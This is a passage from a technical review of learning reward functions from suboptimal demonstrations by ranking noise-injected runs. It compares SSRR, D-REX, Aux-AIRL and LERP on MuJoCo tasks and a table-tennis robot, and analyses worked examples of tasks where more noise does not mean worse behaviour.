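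Chen and colleagues also report that SSRR's reward ranked 87.5% of pairs of runs correctly on HalfCheetah, compared with 79.4% for D-REX's. The figures were 85.4% and 80.2% on Hopper, and 88.0% and 68.1% on Ant. A correlation near zero usually goes with a ranking accuracy near 50%, so D-REX's 80.2% on Hopper probably also comes from AIRL runs. Except on Ant, the gaps in accuracy are smaller than the correlations might suggest.

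### The policies trained on them

For each task, the researchers then trained policies on the SSRR and D-REX rewards that correlated best with the true return. A real user could not make that choice, as Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Aux-AIRL*, point out. Runs did not end early under either method. The figures are true returns:

| Task | Demonstrations | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | SSRR | D-REX |
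|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1 | 1,085 | 1,085 | 2,853 | 1,619 |
| Hopper | 4 | 1,130 | 1,253 | 3,298 | 1,574 |
| Ant | 10 | 1,157 | 1,202 | 3,944 | 2,185 |

SSRR scored 76% more than D-REX on HalfCheetah, 110% more on Hopper and 81% more on Ant. It beat the average demonstration by 163%, 192% and 241%. (The introduction gives 141% for Ant, which does not fit the table or the paper's average of about 200%.) These differences are large, but they are between complete methods. Training a policy with the D-REX loss on Noisy-AIRL runs would have shown how much of the gain on Hopper came from the regression, since that combination already had a reward correlation of 0.880 there.

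An independent rerun found a much smaller advantage. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, tested both methods with PPO and averaged the results over three seeds:

| Task | Average demonstration | SSRR return | D-REX return | SSRR correlation | D-REX correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
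| HalfCheetah | 1,129 | 1,991 ± 734 | 1,724 ± 401 | 0.986 | 0.900 |
| Hopper | 1,305 | 1,477 ± 584 | 1,316 ± 82 | 0.822 | 0.412 |

SSRR again had the more accurate reward on both tasks, but its returns were only 15% and 12% higher, well within the spread between seeds. On HalfCheetah, its correlation was higher than in the original experiments, but its return was about 30% lower. The two studies used different demonstrations and training algorithms. Li and colleagues also had less reason to tune SSRR, since they were testing it as a competitor to their own method. Their results still make it doubtful that a higher correlation reliably leads to a proportionally better policy.

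Li and colleagues could not get meaningful results from SSRR on Atari games. They think the cause is probably AIRL, which often does badly with image inputs. The original paper includes Atari noise curves but no Atari scores for SSRR. A method that depends on a rough reward can fail at the first step, while D-REX needs only a cloned policy to begin.

Li and colleagues agree that order alone gives too little information. Their method assumes that the difference in return between two runs is proportional to the difference in their noise levels. It uses the difference in noise to arrange the runs in the network's internal representation, without scoring any runs with a rough reward.

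SSRR also has difficulty with demonstrations of mixed quality. *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (Zhang, Cao et al., 2021) tested SSRR and D-REX on demonstrations from five policies of very different quality, the weakest worse than random. Neither method did well on Reacher or Ant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that adding noise to a run that is already worse than random does not necessarily make it worse, so the automatic labels may have been wrong.

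Even with decent demonstrations, the curve does not cover the worst behavior. At ε = 1 the policy is random, and a random HalfCheetah more or less stays where it is. Chen and colleagues note in their follow-up that a policy that runs backward scores lower, but the noisy runs contain few examples of this. They also note that noise has little effect while a robot is idle and a large effect during a maneuver. Performance can therefore drop by very different amounts in two runs with the same ε, but the sigmoid assigns both the same target.

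### The table-tennis robot

Chen and colleagues also tested SSRR on a physical robot, a Sawyer arm with seven joints that had to return a table-tennis ball with topspin. They guided the arm by hand through five deliberately mediocre strokes, in which the ball narrowly cleared the net, traveled slowly and had little spin. A machine fed the balls at a constant speed and angle, and two cameras tracked their flight.

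The robot receives speed commands for its joints, and the researchers could not simply replace these with random speeds. Instead, they added random Gaussian disturbances to each joint's speed, which kept the movement smooth. They used nine noise levels, numbered from 0 to 8 by how many disturbances they added, not by a probability like ε. Performance became clearly worse as the level rose.

The researchers compared the five demonstrations with five strokes by the AIRL policy and ten successful strokes by the final SSRR policy. They did not measure spin directly. A ball with topspin drops faster than gravity alone would make it, so they used its downward acceleration as a substitute:

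| Average per stroke | Demonstrations | AIRL | SSRR | SSRR compared with demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return speed (pixels per second) | 122.8 | 107.1 | 162.0 | +32% |
| Downward acceleration (pixels per second squared) | 319.0 | 331.0 | 363.6 | +14% |
| Learned reward | 61.8 | 73.7 | 86.3 | +40% |

The claim of 32% faster returns follows from the first row. The abstract also claims 40% more topspin, but the acceleration rose by only 14%. Gravity contributes to every ball's acceleration, so it would make sense to subtract it before comparing spin, though the paper doesn't mention doing this. Getting 40% would require subtracting about 207.5 pixels per second squared. If that were all gravity, one pixel would span almost 5 centimeters, more than the width of the ball. The learned reward did rise by 40%, so the topspin figure may come from the wrong row.

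The increases in speed and downward acceleration were statistically significant at the 5% level. The higher learned reward is weaker evidence, because reinforcement learning trained the policy to maximize that reward. SSRR's averages leave out its failed strokes, so they don't show how often the robot succeeds. The researchers did not run D-REX on the robot, so the experiment does not show whether the fitted curve produced a better stroke than a simple ranking by noise would have.

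## Does the shape of the curve matter, or only its direction?

SSRR outscored D-REX in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, but the two methods differ in so many ways that the sigmoid may not be the reason. Cui and colleagues tested this in a short workshop study in 2021 by replacing the curve and leaving the rest of the procedure alone. (Scott Niekum worked on both this study and the original D-REX paper.)

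The researchers used HalfCheetah and Hopper, with demonstrations that scored 1,085 and 1,130. SSRR's results varied widely between training runs, which they traced to the AIRL training at the start and the reinforcement learning at the end. To compare curves, they trained AIRL once, kept its policy and rough reward fixed, and generated one set of noisy runs. They then trained each variant three times and averaged the results.

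### Three tests of the curve

The first test removed the curve and trained the new reward network to reproduce the rough AIRL totals directly, whatever the noise level. The resulting policies scored −334, −273 and −248 on HalfCheetah, far below the demonstration, and between 1,007 and 1,024 on Hopper, slightly below the demonstrations. Cui and colleagues suspect that AIRL's reward is too erratic to use as a target, especially in states it was not trained on.

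The second test kept a curve but changed its form. The researchers fitted a straight line, a quadratic and an exponential to the AIRL totals, just as SSRR fits a sigmoid. The table shows the average true return with its standard error, and the reward correlation:

| Fitted curve | HalfCheetah return | HalfCheetah correlation | Hopper return | Hopper correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid (SSRR) | 1,149 ± 945 | 0.965 | 1,917 ± 102 | 0.948 |
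| Line | 821 ± 209 | 0.934 | 2,447 ± 199 | 0.966 |
| Quadratic | 775 ± 419 | 0.956 | 1,630 ± 340 | 0.949 |
| Exponential | 476 ± 881 | 0.952 | 2,529 ± 315 | 0.966 |

Cui and colleagues call these results comparable. On Hopper, every curve's average score was higher than the demonstrations', and the line and the exponential scored higher than the sigmoid. The HalfCheetah results are less convincing. Only the sigmoid's average exceeds the demonstration's score, and its three runs scored 1,727, 2,419 and −699. Half of the twelve HalfCheetah runs scored below the demonstration. With so few runs and so much variation, the experiment could easily have missed a large advantage for the sigmoid.

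The third test, on HalfCheetah only, dropped the fitting as well. The researchers picked four curves by hand, all starting at 1 and ending at or near 0:

| Hand-picked curve | Target at ε = 0.1 | Target at ε = 0.5 | Target at ε = 1 | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line: 1 − ε | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 | 4,947 ± 515 |
| Sigmoid: 2 − 2/(1 + e^(−5ε)) | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 3,376 ± 638 |
| Quadratic: (1 − ε)² | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0 | 2,521 ± 798 |
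| Exponential: e^(−5ε) | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 2,046 ± 1,229 |

Every hand-picked curve did better on average than every fitted one, and eleven of the twelve runs beat the demonstration. The hand-picked sigmoid is centered at zero noise, so it isn't S-shaped over this range. It falls fastest at the start, where the curves that Chen and colleagues measured were fairly level.

A hand-picked curve also makes AIRL's rough reward unnecessary. If the target is 1 − ε, the network only learns to estimate how little noise a run contained. This makes SSRR similar to D-REX, which also relies on the assumption that less noise is better.

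### Direction, smoothing and scale

Cui and colleagues hypothesize that SSRR and D-REX can outperform a demonstrator because both constrain the learned reward to be lower for noisier behavior. A reward from AIRL alone has no such constraint and can be wrong in any direction outside the data.

The results fit this explanation, but none of the tests isolates the effect of direction. All the hand-picked curves fall, and the study includes no flat or rising curve for comparison. The first test comes closest, but it removes both the constraint on direction and the smoothing over runs with the same noise level.

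The second test suggests that smoothing matters. A fitted curve takes its direction from the AIRL totals, and the fitted curves led to rewards that correlated at 0.93 or more with the true return. The totals must therefore have fallen as noise increased. If the AIRL reward in the first test behaved similarly, it already had the right direction on average, and the curve helped by removing the scatter around that trend. Chen and colleagues gave this as their reason for fitting a curve.

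Cui and colleagues also suggest that the estimated reward has to drop steeply as soon as noise appears, but the results from their own hand-picked curves don't support this. At zero noise, the line falls at a rate of 1, the quadratic at 2, the sigmoid at 2.5 and the exponential at 5. The line gave the best average return and the exponential gave the worst.

The most puzzling results come from the two straight lines. On HalfCheetah, the fitted line led to an average return of 821 and the hand-picked one, 1 − ε, to 4,947. Both lines fall, and they differ only in slope and height. Apart from the effect of SSRR's penalty on large network weights, this difference should only multiply the learned reward by a constant and add a constant to every step. Neither change affects which policy is best on HalfCheetah, where all runs last equally long. Shape therefore can't explain the sixfold difference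 in returns. The size of the rewards might, because reinforcement learning algorithms are often sensitive to it.

Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) found something similar with a related method in *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*. They train a reward network to output 0 in states from the learner's runs and a constant k in states from an expert's run. They also blend the two runs step by step and give the blends intermediate targets. An equal blend gets 0.5k on a linear scale and about 0.62k on the exponential scale they preferred. The exponential scale made learning faster, but they count it among the "relatively small improvements". The value of k had a large effect, with 10 working best. Their demonstrations came from a fully trained expert and their blends contain no added noise, so this is only indirect evidence about SSRR.

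### Choosing a reward by its true correlation

For both SSRR and D-REX, Chen and colleagues reported scores from rewards they had selected in the same way, by correlation with the true return. A real user could not do this, because anyone who could compute the true return would not need to learn a reward. Cui and colleagues therefore report the average over all their runs.

Their results also suggest that the criterion is poor at telling good rewards apart. These are the three runs with the fitted sigmoid on HalfCheetah:

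| Run | Reward correlation | True return of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.971 | 1,727 |
| 2 | 0.955 | 2,419 |
| 3 | 0.969 | −699 |

The least accurate reward produced the best policy, and a reward with almost the highest correlation produced a policy that ran backward. For the four fitted curves on two tasks, choosing the run with the highest correlation would have picked the best policy once, the middle one four times and the worst three times. Over all twelve fitted runs, correlation and return are nearly unrelated on HalfCheetah, with a coefficient of about −0.1. On Hopper the coefficient is about 0.5. (One sigmoid correlation appears with the same ten digits in both the fitted and the hand-picked results, so at least one entry is probably a copying error.)

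All of these rewards had correlations above 0.91. The criterion is more useful for excluding rewards that have failed completely, such as those D-REX learned from cloned policies on Hopper. Excluding them hides how often a method fails.

A high correlation does not guarantee a usable reward. In the first test, one of the Hopper rewards learned directly from AIRL had a correlation of 0.939, but the policy trained on it scored 1,007. Chen and colleagues had the same problem in their follow-up to SSRR, where they again selected rewards by true correlation. One of their new variants averaged a correlation of 0.941 on Ant, but the policy trained on its best reward scored 956, while the demonstrations averaged 1,298.

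### The case against D-REX's loss

The midpoint result is a weak argument against D-REX. Chen and colleagues criticized D-REX because this result implies that its loss favors a straight noise–performance curve when noise levels are evenly spaced. But in tests by Cui and colleagues, the line beat the sigmoid on Hopper and among the hand-picked curves on HalfCheetah. It did worse only among the fitted curves on HalfCheetah, where the sigmoid's standard error was nearly three times the gap between the two. A closer fit to the real curve apparently did not lead to a better policy.

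We can't conclude that D-REX's loss is as good as SSRR's, because Cui and colleagues did not test D-REX, and regressing a reward onto a line is different from ranking pairs. On identical Noisy-AIRL runs, SSRR's advantage in reward correlation was too small on HalfCheetah and Hopper to predict which policy would be better. But it was very large on Ant, which Cui and colleagues did not include.

If the straight line does not explain D-REX's result on Ant, the way the two losses treat large differences might. The pairwise loss has little effect once two runs are well separated. Its slope with respect to the difference in learned returns is 0.5 when the returns are equal, but only 0.007 when the better run is 5 points ahead. A squared error keeps correcting the reward until each total matches its target. Fitting a straight line to the Ant data and regressing the reward onto it would show whether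 SSRR's advantage there comes from the sigmoid or from having fixed targets.

A later ablation suggests that the amount of noise is useful as well as the order. Li and colleagues removed the term that arranges snippets by their difference in noise from their method, leaving only the ranking loss. The average return fell from about 4,960 to 1,898 on HalfCheetah and from 2,073 to 1,421 on Hopper. On Atari, the term raised the average score in four of six games, made almost no difference in Breakout and slightly lowered the score in Pong.

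This term is based on the assumption that return changes in proportion to noise, which is again a straight line. To support it, Li and colleagues prove that the difference in return between two policies is at most 2r/(1 − γ)² times the distance between the policies, where r is the largest reward in absolute value. In the robot tasks, the distance is the difference in noise level. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, a difference of 0.05 gives a limit of 1,000, but no two returns can differ by more than 200, so the theorem gives no useful limit for noise levels that far apart.

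The ablation is better evidence than the theorem, but it has no control in which the network receives the wrong distances. So some of the improvement could come from the extra training of the representation, regardless of how the noise levels are spaced.

### Aux-AIRL

If direction is all that matters, most of SSRR's steps are unnecessary. Cui and colleagues followed this idea in Aux-AIRL, which has no curve, no second reward network and no separate reinforcement learning stage at the end. It runs AIRL once, with an auxiliary term added to the discriminator's loss:

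L_aux = E[V(π_ε) | ε ≥ ε₀] − E[V(π_ε) | ε < ε₀].

Here V(π_ε) is the expected return of the noisy policy under the learned reward, and ε₀ is a fixed threshold. The first average is over the noisier policies, and the second is over the cleaner ones. If these averages are 40 and 55, the term is −15. Widening the gap to 30 lowers the term to −30, so training pushes the rewards of the two groups apart.

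To calculate the term, Cui and colleagues use the version of AIRL in which the discriminator's network has the form

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s),

where s′ is the next state, g is the reward and h is an estimate of how good a state is. In theory, f approximates the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average behavior in that state. A standard identity expresses the difference in value between two policies as a discounted sum of advantages, so the algorithm can sum f along the noisy runs. In such a sum, each h cancels against the one from the next step, leaving only those for the first and last states. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the last is multiplied by about 0.00004. If the runs start in similar states, the term therefore compares little besides the discounted totals of g.

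Aux-AIRL beat AIRL on both tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | AIRL | Aux-AIRL | SSRR in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,873 ± 87 | 2,192 ± 103 | 1,149 ± 945 |
| Hopper | 1,130 | 1,189 ± 31 | 1,454 ± 15 | 1,917 ± 102 |

The improvements are 17% and 22%. The AIRL score for Hopper reappears in the appendix as Noisy-AIRL, so the baseline probably also trained on noisy behavior. If so, the improvement came from the auxiliary term rather than the noisy data. The appendix also varies the number of Hopper demonstrations from one to four. Aux-AIRL scored 21% to 27% higher each time, and both methods scored highest with a single demonstration.

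AIRL alone beat the HalfCheetah demonstration by 73%, so outperforming the demonstrator on that task requires no assumption about noise. Cui and colleagues describe Aux-AIRL as comparable with SSRR on HalfCheetah but do not compare the two on Hopper, where Aux-AIRL scored 24% less than SSRR. On HalfCheetah, Aux-AIRL scored less than half as much as the hand-picked line. Keeping only the direction made the method simpler and its results steadier, but its scores did not match those from the best of the curves.

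Two of the limitations that Cui and colleagues list may explain this. Aux-AIRL only checks whether the noise exceeds the threshold ε₀, so it treats a run just above ε₀ the same as a completely random one. The auxiliary term also conflicts with AIRL's main loss, which favors actions that resemble the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator runs slowly, the main loss keeps the policy near that pace while the auxiliary term may favor a faster one.

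They also note that both tasks reward running faster, which makes them easy to extrapolate.

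## On which tasks does more noise not mean worse behavior?

HalfCheetah and Hopper suit the ranking assumption as well as they suit extrapolation. Moving forward takes coordination, and random joint commands destroy it. On other tasks, noise can leave the return unchanged or even raise it, for several reasons:

| Cause | Return as noise increases | Effect on the automatic ranking |
|---|---|---|
| The clone is no better than chance | Stays level or rises | Meaningless or reversed |
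| The clone gets stuck | Rises, then falls | Wrong at the lowest levels |
| Danger lies on the skilled route | Falls, then rises | Wrong at the upper levels |
| Success is all or nothing | Drops at once, then stays level | Meaningless after the drop |
| Noise hits moments that don't matter | Falls on average, with wide variation | Wrong for many individual pairs |
| Random behavior is not the worst | Falls | Correct, but the worst behavior is missing |
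| Doing nothing is the safe choice | Can rise | Idle runs wrongly placed last |

### Clones that noise improves

Adding noise moves a policy toward random behavior, so it tends to help a policy that does worse than random. If all mistakes are equally bad, this applies to any clone that picks the best action less often than a random guess would. In the original experiments, the HalfCheetah clone may have come closest to doing worse than random, but it was presumably still better, because returns on those tasks fell nearly monotonically with noise. Zhang and colleagues suspected that labels were wrong for this reason in their tests with demonstrators of mixed quality.

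A clone that is good at a task can also get stuck. Brown and colleagues give the example of Breakout, where the player has to release a new ball after missing the old one. A clone that always takes its most probable action may never do this, and then it waits indefinitely with lives remaining.

Noise can free a Breakout clone that is stuck because it doesn't release the ball. Breakout has four actions, so at ε = 0.02 the chance that a random action releases the ball is 0.02/4, or 0.5%, at each step. The average wait is 200 steps, compared with 16 at ε = 0.25. The Breakout clone averaged about 30 points over a game of five balls. If a noise-free clone scored six points with the first ball and then got stuck, a little noise would multiply its score by five. D-REX would still rank the stuck run first, because it assumes that less noise means better behavior. This is why the Atari noise levels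 start at 0.02 instead of 0.

Raising the lowest noise level is enough in Breakout because the clone needs only a single action to get unstuck. If it needed three particular actions in a row, random actions would produce them about once in eight million steps at ε = 0.02, but about once in 500 at ε = 0.5. The best return could then occur in the middle of the noise schedule, and removing the lowest level would not fix the ranking.

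### Danger on the skilled route

Even a clone that never makes a mistake can produce a wrong ranking. Suppose an agent starts at one end of a 20-cell corridor that leads to a 10-cell bridge, with the goal on the far side. It can step forward, back, left or right. If it steps sideways, it bumps into a wall in the corridor but falls off the bridge. Crossing scores 10, falling scores -10, and either one ends the run. A run that does neither within 60 steps scores 0.

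Without noise, the clone walks straight ahead and scores 10. At ε = 0.2, it steps forward with probability 0.85 and in each of the other directions with probability 0.05. It reaches the bridge after about 25 steps. On the bridge, it has a 10% chance of falling at every step, and crossing takes about 11 steps because it occasionally steps back. It therefore crosses with probability 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, and its average return is 0.31 × 10 − 0.69 × 10, or −3.8.

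A random policy steps forward and back equally often, and after 60 steps it is typically only about five cells from where it started. Fewer than one run in 2,000 reaches the bridge, so the average return is almost exactly 0. These are approximate results for the whole range:

| Noise level | Runs that cross | Runs that fall | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 58% | 42% | 2 |
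| 0.2 | 31% | 69% | −4 |
| 0.3 | 15% | 85% | −7 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 92% | −9 |
| 0.75 | under 1% | 24% | −2 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The return falls as noise increases to about ε = 0.5, then recovers because a noisier agent is less likely to reach the bridge. With the five noise levels that D-REX uses on Atari, five of the ten pairs would be ranked in the wrong order. The clone is far better than a random policy, as D-REX requires, but the assumption that more noise means worse behavior still fails.

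The same can happen wherever skill brings an agent closer to danger. A robot too clumsy to pick up a glass cannot drop it.

Chen and colleagues observed a similar dip in a real experiment, although they weakened the policy by penalizing network weights instead of adding noise. In their follow-up to SSRR, they trained several imitation policies with increasing penalties and assumed that a larger penalty would make the policy worse. Policies with penalties of 1 and 100 performed well, but the one with a penalty of 10 behaved randomly. They mention this while discussing the method's poor results on Ant, where the resulting rewards had an average correlation of only 0.741 with the true return.

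### Levels that fail alike

If success is all or nothing and failure carries no extra penalty, the return drops as noise increases and then stays low. Suppose a robot has to insert a plug, which takes 40 precise steps, and a single random action ruins the attempt. The success rate is then (1 − ε)⁴⁰, which is 13% at ε = 0.05, 1.5% at 0.1 and 0.15% at 0.15.

D-REX's schedule for robots has 20 noise levels, and the policy would nearly always fail at the 17 levels from 0.15 upward. This means 136 of the 190 pairs of levels would compare one failure with another. Discarding pairs with a gap below 0.3 hardly helps, because 66 of the remaining 105 pairs still do so. The labels on these pairs carry no information about success. They may still be useful if less noise brings the plug closer to the socket even when the policy fails, but a network can fit them equally well by penalizing jerky movement.

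Hopper's return may have changed little as noise increased in the SSRR experiments. Neither the SSRR loss nor the D-REX loss produced a useful reward from the cloned policy's noisy runs, which suggests that the runs were the cause. The clone may have fallen over early at every noise level, though this is only a guess. Because falling did not end a run, the clone would then have spent most of each run on the ground, and the runs would have differed little in return.

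Recent measurements on simulated robot hands show how much the damage from noise depends on the task. Tang, He and colleagues (2026), in *AWLS*, a paper on learning from demonstrations of mixed quality, used four tasks from DexArt, in which a robot hand operates objects with moving parts. They started with expert policies that succeeded almost every time and added a disturbance η to the actions. Every 0.1 seconds, it changed according to

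ηₜ₊₁ = ηₜ − 0.015 ηₜ + σ √0.1 ξₜ,

where ξₜ is a random number from a standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength of the noise. Only 1.5% of the old disturbance fades at each step, so a push in one direction lasts for several seconds. The researchers adjusted σ for each task until the success rate fell below 20%:

| DexArt task | Noise strength σ | Success rate with noise |
|---|---|---|
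| Bucket | 0.15 | 18% |
| Laptop | 0.4 | 16% |
| Toilet | 0.6 | 14% |
| Faucet | 0.6 | 19% |

Noise clearly made the experts worse, but it took four times as much on the faucet and toilet tasks as on the bucket task. If noise levels are evenly spaced over a range that suits the faucet task, nearly all of them could be past the point where the experts fail at the bucket task.

The noisy actions also looked worse by another measure. Tang and colleagues trained a critic, a network that estimates how much an action helps the robot succeed, on equal numbers of clean and noisy demonstrations. The critic had no information about which demonstrations contained noise, yet it rated a clean action above a noisy one in 85% to 92% of comparisons. Ranking clean above noisy would therefore have been mostly right on these tasks.

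These results don't transfer directly to D-REX. Tang and colleagues report only one noise strength per task, so the shape of the performance curve between zero noise and that strength is unknown. They also disturbed experts instead of clones, and their noise was correlated over time, while D-REX draws each random action independently. Independent disturbances partly cancel out, so over 100 steps they add up to about 10 times the size of a single one, whereas a constant push adds up to 100 times. D-REX's noise might therefore do less damage to a slow, smooth movement, which would flatten the start of the curve.

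### Noise at moments that don't matter

Chen and colleagues noted that noise does less harm while a robot is idle than during a maneuver. The damage therefore depends on when the random actions happen as well as how many there are.

If only 10 of a run's 100 steps matter and we compare runs at noise levels ε = 0.2 and ε = 0.3, the noisier run has fewer random actions at the critical steps in 22% of pairs and the same number in another 18%. If all 100 steps mattered equally, it would have fewer in only about 4%. The average return still falls as noise increases, so these ranking errors are due to chance, and more runs would help the reward network learn the overall trend.

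### Worse than random, and better than trying

Tasks often allow behavior that is worse than random. A HalfCheetah that runs backward, as one policy trained by Cui and colleagues does, scores lower than one that moves at random.

D-REX's labels can be entirely correct here, but the noisy runs contain little sustained backward running, so the reward network's output for it is an extrapolation. The do-nothing trajectories that Brown and colleagues added for Atari supply similar missing data, but only for idleness.

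Added noise also reproduces human mistakes poorly. Tang and colleagues describe their noise as an imperfect stand-in for them, because people hesitate, take indirect paths and grasp objects again. In 70 successful human demonstrations of inserting a tube, they marked the steps with detours, hesitation or jerky movement, then checked how often these steps fell in the half of the run that their critic rated lower. That half contained 64% of detour steps and 71% of hesitation steps, but only 51% of jerky ones, about what chance would give. The critic learned only from success, so nothing in its training penalized jerkiness that does not delay the task. Jerkiness is the fault that random actions produce most reliably, but on this task it had little to do with progress.

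Sometimes the best choice is not to act at all. Suppose a wind now blows across the bridge and has a 10% chance of knocking the agent off at each step. Even a perfect walker gets across in only 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰), for an average return of −3, while staying in the corridor scores 0. Crossing has the higher average return only if the risk per step is below about 6.7%.

In this version, noise can raise the return by keeping the agent off the bridge. Ranking do-nothing runs last would make the problem worse, because doing nothing is the best available behavior.

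### What wrong labels do to the learned reward

Adding more pairs reduces the effect of random label errors on the reward but increases the effect of systematic ones. Suppose 36% of the labels comparing two noise levels are wrong because returns vary from run to run. The chance that most labels are wrong is 17% with 11 independently drawn pairs, but only about 0.2% with 101. On the bridge without wind, 69% of the labels that place ε = 0.2 above a random policy are wrong. The chance that most labels are wrong is then 91% with 11 pairs and almost 100% with 101.

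These errors also follow a pattern the network can learn. At ε = 0.2, every run that ends in a fall gets a better label than nearly every random run, so the training data consistently ranks falling above staying safely in the corridor.

The pairwise loss shows the effect. Take equal numbers of pairs from each combination of ε = 0, 0.2 and 1, and suppose the network already has the true reward. Whenever a run with a fall meets a random run, the label favors the fall although its true return is 10 points lower, and the loss for that pair is about 10. Averaged over all pairs, these candidate rewards have the following losses:

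| Reward function | Average loss |
|---|---|
| True reward | 2.4 |
| True reward, shrunk to about a tenth | 0.54 |
| Zero everywhere | 0.69 |
| One point per cell of forward progress | 0.08 |

Shrinking the true reward lowers its loss because wrong labels then add less to it. The best scale is about a tenth, but even then the progress reward fits far better. The progress reward, which has no penalty for falling, gives 30 points to a clean run, about 26 to a run at ε = 0.2 and only a few to a random run. This is the order that D-REX assumes.

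The progress reward does no harm on the original bridge, because crossing safely makes the most progress. A wrong ranking can therefore still lead to a good policy. On the windy bridge, though, trying to cross earns about 26 points of progress on average, while stopping at the last corridor cell earns 19. An agent trained on the progress reward would try to cross, and would fall in about two runs out of three.

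More runs, more snippets or more reward networks would not correct this, because they all use the same labels. Correcting it requires information about what happened in the runs, such as a person's judgment that falling is worse than standing still.

### When human labels are wrong too

Learning from preferences can tolerate a moderate number of random errors. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on existing recordings and 2,000 labeled pairs, then corrupted some of the labels. Performance declined gradually on a four-legged robot as the share of corrupted labels rose to 20%, and dropped noticeably on a two-legged one only at 20%. Some corrupted preferences became ties, so fewer than 20% were reversed. On the four-legged robot, the performance of every method they tested dropped as corruption approached 50%.

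Human labels can be just as bad. Yang and colleagues examined two sets of human preferences for a task from the Adroit collection, in which a simulated robot hand has to reorient a pen. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs in one set and 55% in the other. With 100 pairs, coin tosses would be wrong at least 60 times in about 3% of cases and at least 55 times in about 18%, so the second set is hard to distinguish from guessing. The raters may also have cared about something that the reward formula leaves out, such as a steady grip.

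Even so, the researchers' method scored 70.2 and 89.0 on these tasks, while LiRE, a rival trained on the same labels, scored 4.5 and 14.4, so good scores do not show that the labels were good. For the pen task, Yang and colleagues added a behavior-cloning component, so much of the skill may have come from the recordings. D-REX's final policy learns only from the learned reward, so it cannot fall back on copying the recordings.

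### Checks without the true reward

A user of D-REX cannot plot true returns, but can detect many of these problems by watching some of the runs. A good first check is to compare the clone with a random policy. If an observer cannot tell which one is attempting the task, adding noise to the clone will not produce a useful ranking. This check takes only a few minutes, but it would not catch the bridge problem, where the clone is obviously better than a random policy.

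Finding a dip in performance at middle noise levels requires comparisons across the schedule. A person could judge 20 pairs for each of three contrasts: no noise against light noise, light against heavy, and heavy against random. The user could accept a contrast if at least 15 of the 20 judgments agree with the noise labels. Labels no better than coin tosses would pass 2% of the time, while labels that are 86% correct would pass 95% of the time. On the bridge, the contrast between heavy noise and random behavior would clearly fail. The three contrasts need 60 judgments, about as many as ranking 12 demonstrations, which offsets part of the labor that D-REX saves.

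The Adroit results are a reason to ask specific questions about a run, such as "Did the robot fall?" or "Did it reach the socket?", because these are easier to answer reliably than "Which run is better?"

*Imitating the Imperfect* already uses a similar check successfully. It estimates the quality of demonstrations without labels, but the estimates sometimes come out reversed, with good actions marked as bad. An expert therefore checks five state–action pairs, and if most are reversed, the algorithm flips every estimate. In a later test, checking a single pair worked about as well. One pair can be enough because the estimates in this method are nearly all right or nearly all reversed. In the tests with widely varying demonstrators, they were over 99.9% accurate once correctly oriented. Noise rankings, however, can be right in one part of the schedule and wrong in another, so they need checks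 at several noise levels, and flipping the whole ranking would not repair a dip.

Plateaus are easier to find because simple measurements can reveal them. The user can record how long runs last, how far the robot moves, how often it falls and whether it finishes, then plot each against the noise level. If none of these changes between ε = 0.3 and ε = 0.9, the order of the levels in that range probably gives little information about performance. It is also evidence of a plateau if a reward network cannot distinguish two levels in new runs. But a network that can distinguish them does not rule out a plateau, because it can recognize noise by its jerkiness even when every run fails.

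Once the user knows which noise levels don't rank behavior correctly, the simplest fix is to remove or change them. On the bridge, keeping only 0.02, 0.25 and 0.5 puts all three average returns in the right order, but the user loses the random runs as examples. For the plug that takes 40 precise steps, runs at noise levels of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 would succeed 100%, 67%, 45% and 20% of the time, which is a usable ranking. The user has to decide separately whether to include do-nothing runs, and should leave them out on a task where waiting is safe. If no choice of levels gives an order that a person would accept, the user needs another way to produce or rank worse behavior.

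## How else can worse behavior be produced or ranked automatically?

To handle runs that noise levels put in the wrong order, researchers have tried changing how much each label counts and making behavior worse by means other than random actions. Most of the replacements for random actions rely on a similar assumption, that performance changes steadily as some setting is adjusted.

### Giving the noise labels different weights

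LERP, a method from Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, makes noisy runs in the same way as D-REX but changes the pairwise loss. It divides the difference in learned return by a number w that depends on the two noise levels. If run 1 has the lower noise level ε₁ and run 2 the higher level ε₂, the probability that run 1 is better becomes

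P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂) / w)), where w = √(log ε₂ − log ε₁).

In D-REX, w is always 1. The table shows how strongly a pair pulls on the reward while the two learned returns are equal, and how far apart the returns must be before P reaches 0.9:

| Noise levels | w | Pull at equal returns | Difference needed for P = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 1.72 | 0.29 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 1.8 |
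| 0.50 and 0.55 | 0.31 | 1.62 | 0.7 |
| 0.90 and 0.95 | 0.23 | 2.15 | 0.5 |
| Any pair in D-REX | 1 | 0.50 | 2.2 |

The last column makes sense, because runs with very different noise levels should end up further apart than runs with similar ones. But LERP also gives the most influence to pairs with similar noise levels, whose labels are the least reliable. At ε = 0.90 and 0.95, for example, both policies are nearly random, so the label is close to a coin toss. On the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues instead discarded all pairs whose noise levels differed by less than 0.3.

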